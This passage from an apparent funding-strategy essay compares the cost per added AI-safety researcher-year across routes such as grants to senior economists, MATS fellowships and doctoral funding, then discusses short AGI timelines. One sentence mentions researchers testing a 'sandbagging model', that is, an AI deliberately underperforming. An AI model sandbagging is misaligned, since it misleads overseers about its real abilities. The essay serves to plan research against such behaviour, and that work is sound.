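cost per added researcher-year = programme cost ÷ (participants × share who stay because of the programme × years they stay × share of their time on safety).

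"Added" means that the year would not have happened without the programme. Published figures supply part of the cost for each route.

- **Senior economist.** The average Alignment Project grant was about $600,000. If each grant supports two senior economists (an assumption), that is $300,000 each.
- **Conversion.** Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* records a grant of $239,000, or about $13,300 for each of that year's 18 fellows. Other funders may have paid for part of the programme.
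- **Newcomer.** MATS offered each fellow $15,000 as a stipend and $12,000 for computing in summer 2026. The total of $27,000 leaves out housing, meals and staff.
- **Student of a game theorist.** The Cooperative AI Foundation gives its top-ranked fellows up to $40,000 a year for three years, or $120,000.

Everything else in the table is an assumption, except the results in the last column.

| Route | Cost per person | Stay because of the programme | Years | Time on safety | Cost per added year |
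|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior economist | $300,000 | 25% | 8 | 25% | $600,000 |
| Conversion | $13,300 | 20% | 5 | 50% | $27,000 |
| Newcomer | $27,000 | 20% | 5 | 100% | $27,000 |
| Student of a game theorist | $120,000 | 20% | 5 | 100% | $120,000 |

Converting established researchers and training newcomers cost the same per added year only by coincidence, and including the missing costs would make the two figures differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* gives another published price for training, $34,147 to sponsor two MATS scholars, or about $17,000 each. At that price, a newcomer would cost about $17,000 per added year instead of $27,000.

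The most important input is the share of fellows who stay because of the programme. If a planner wrongly used MATS's 80% placement rate for this share, the cost per added year would fall to $6,750. If the true share is 4%, because nearly all fellows would have entered the field anyway, the cost rises to $135,000, and training newcomers becomes more expensive than supporting doctoral students. Both values are compatible with the published surveys.

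The formula makes senior economists look very expensive because it counts the whole grant as a recruitment cost. But most of a $600,000 grant pays for research, which has value even if nobody changes career. If a funder would have paid $500,000 for the papers alone, only $100,000 of the grant went to recruitment. The cost per added year is then $100,000, less than for the doctoral students.

The formula also leaves out the economist's own students. Suppose each senior economist who stays because of the grant leads four students into AI safety who would otherwise have chosen another subject, and each student works on it full time for five years. Adding two years of the economist's own time makes 22 years. With a 25% chance of success, the funder gets 5.5 added years for $300,000, or about $55,000 per year. With nine students, the cost per added year drops to about $26,000, slightly less than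 for a newcomer. Nine is a lot for one professor in eight years, but four seems possible at a large department.

A cheaper way of approaching senior economists could also change the ranking. At the table's rates, each one yields half an added year, so recruitment would beat training newcomers only if it cost less than $13,500 per person. A retreat might cost less than that, but it would also persuade fewer people. If only 5% stayed because of it, it would have to cost less than $2,700 per person.

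The available data therefore cannot show which route is best. The estimated cost of training a newcomer varies 20-fold across plausible values of one unmeasured input, while the gap between that route and the doctoral one is less than fivefold. The calculation does rule out paying for a senior economist's time as if it were ordinary research labour. A grant of that size makes sense only if the funder wants the research itself or has good reason to expect students and influence to follow.

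### Short timelines and AI that proves theorems

Speed matters more if powerful AI arrives soon. In January 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, took 2033 as a central estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, with a 20% chance that it arrives by 2028. The term roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033.

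At the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount, work that begins in five years is worth about a third as much as the same work today. This raises the cost of the doctoral route from $120,000 to about $366,000 per added year. For newcomers who begin within a year, the cost rises only from $27,000 to about $34,000. This comparison overstates the difference, because doctoral students publish long before they graduate. Funding students who are already halfway through their doctorates would avoid much of the delay.

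Senior economists and postdocs who switch to AI safety can start within months. But starting quickly helps only if they work on the right problem, and a theorist who spends her first year learning how developers train models loses part of that advantage.

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so skill at proofs is becoming less scarce. Proofs are a large part of what economic theorists contribute, and doctoral students in theory spend years learning to write them. Choosing the assumptions is now the harder task, for example noticing that a contract model leaves out sabotage or that bias might not depend on ability alone. Senior theorists have long practice at this, but mostly with firms and markets, so they will still need someone who knows how AI systems behave.

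Coding tools also make it easier for economists to move into AI safety. Kidd's interviewer reports that safety organisations have mostly wanted people who can run experiments quickly, but that this is starting to change as AI agents take over more of the programming. An economist who could not have tested a sandbagging model two years ago may now be able to direct an agent to do it. A newcomer can likewise ask an AI system to work through the contract theory. Both changes should reduce the need for a long second training. This should help established researchers most, because they already know one of the two subjects well enough to catch an AI system's mistakes.

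Kidd also describes a now-common strategy of building AI systems that can do much of the alignment research. If it succeeds, the field will mainly need people to state problems precisely and judge the answers. A funder who expects this within a few years has a reason to pay experienced theorists now to write well-specified problems, including ones the theorists don't expect to solve themselves.
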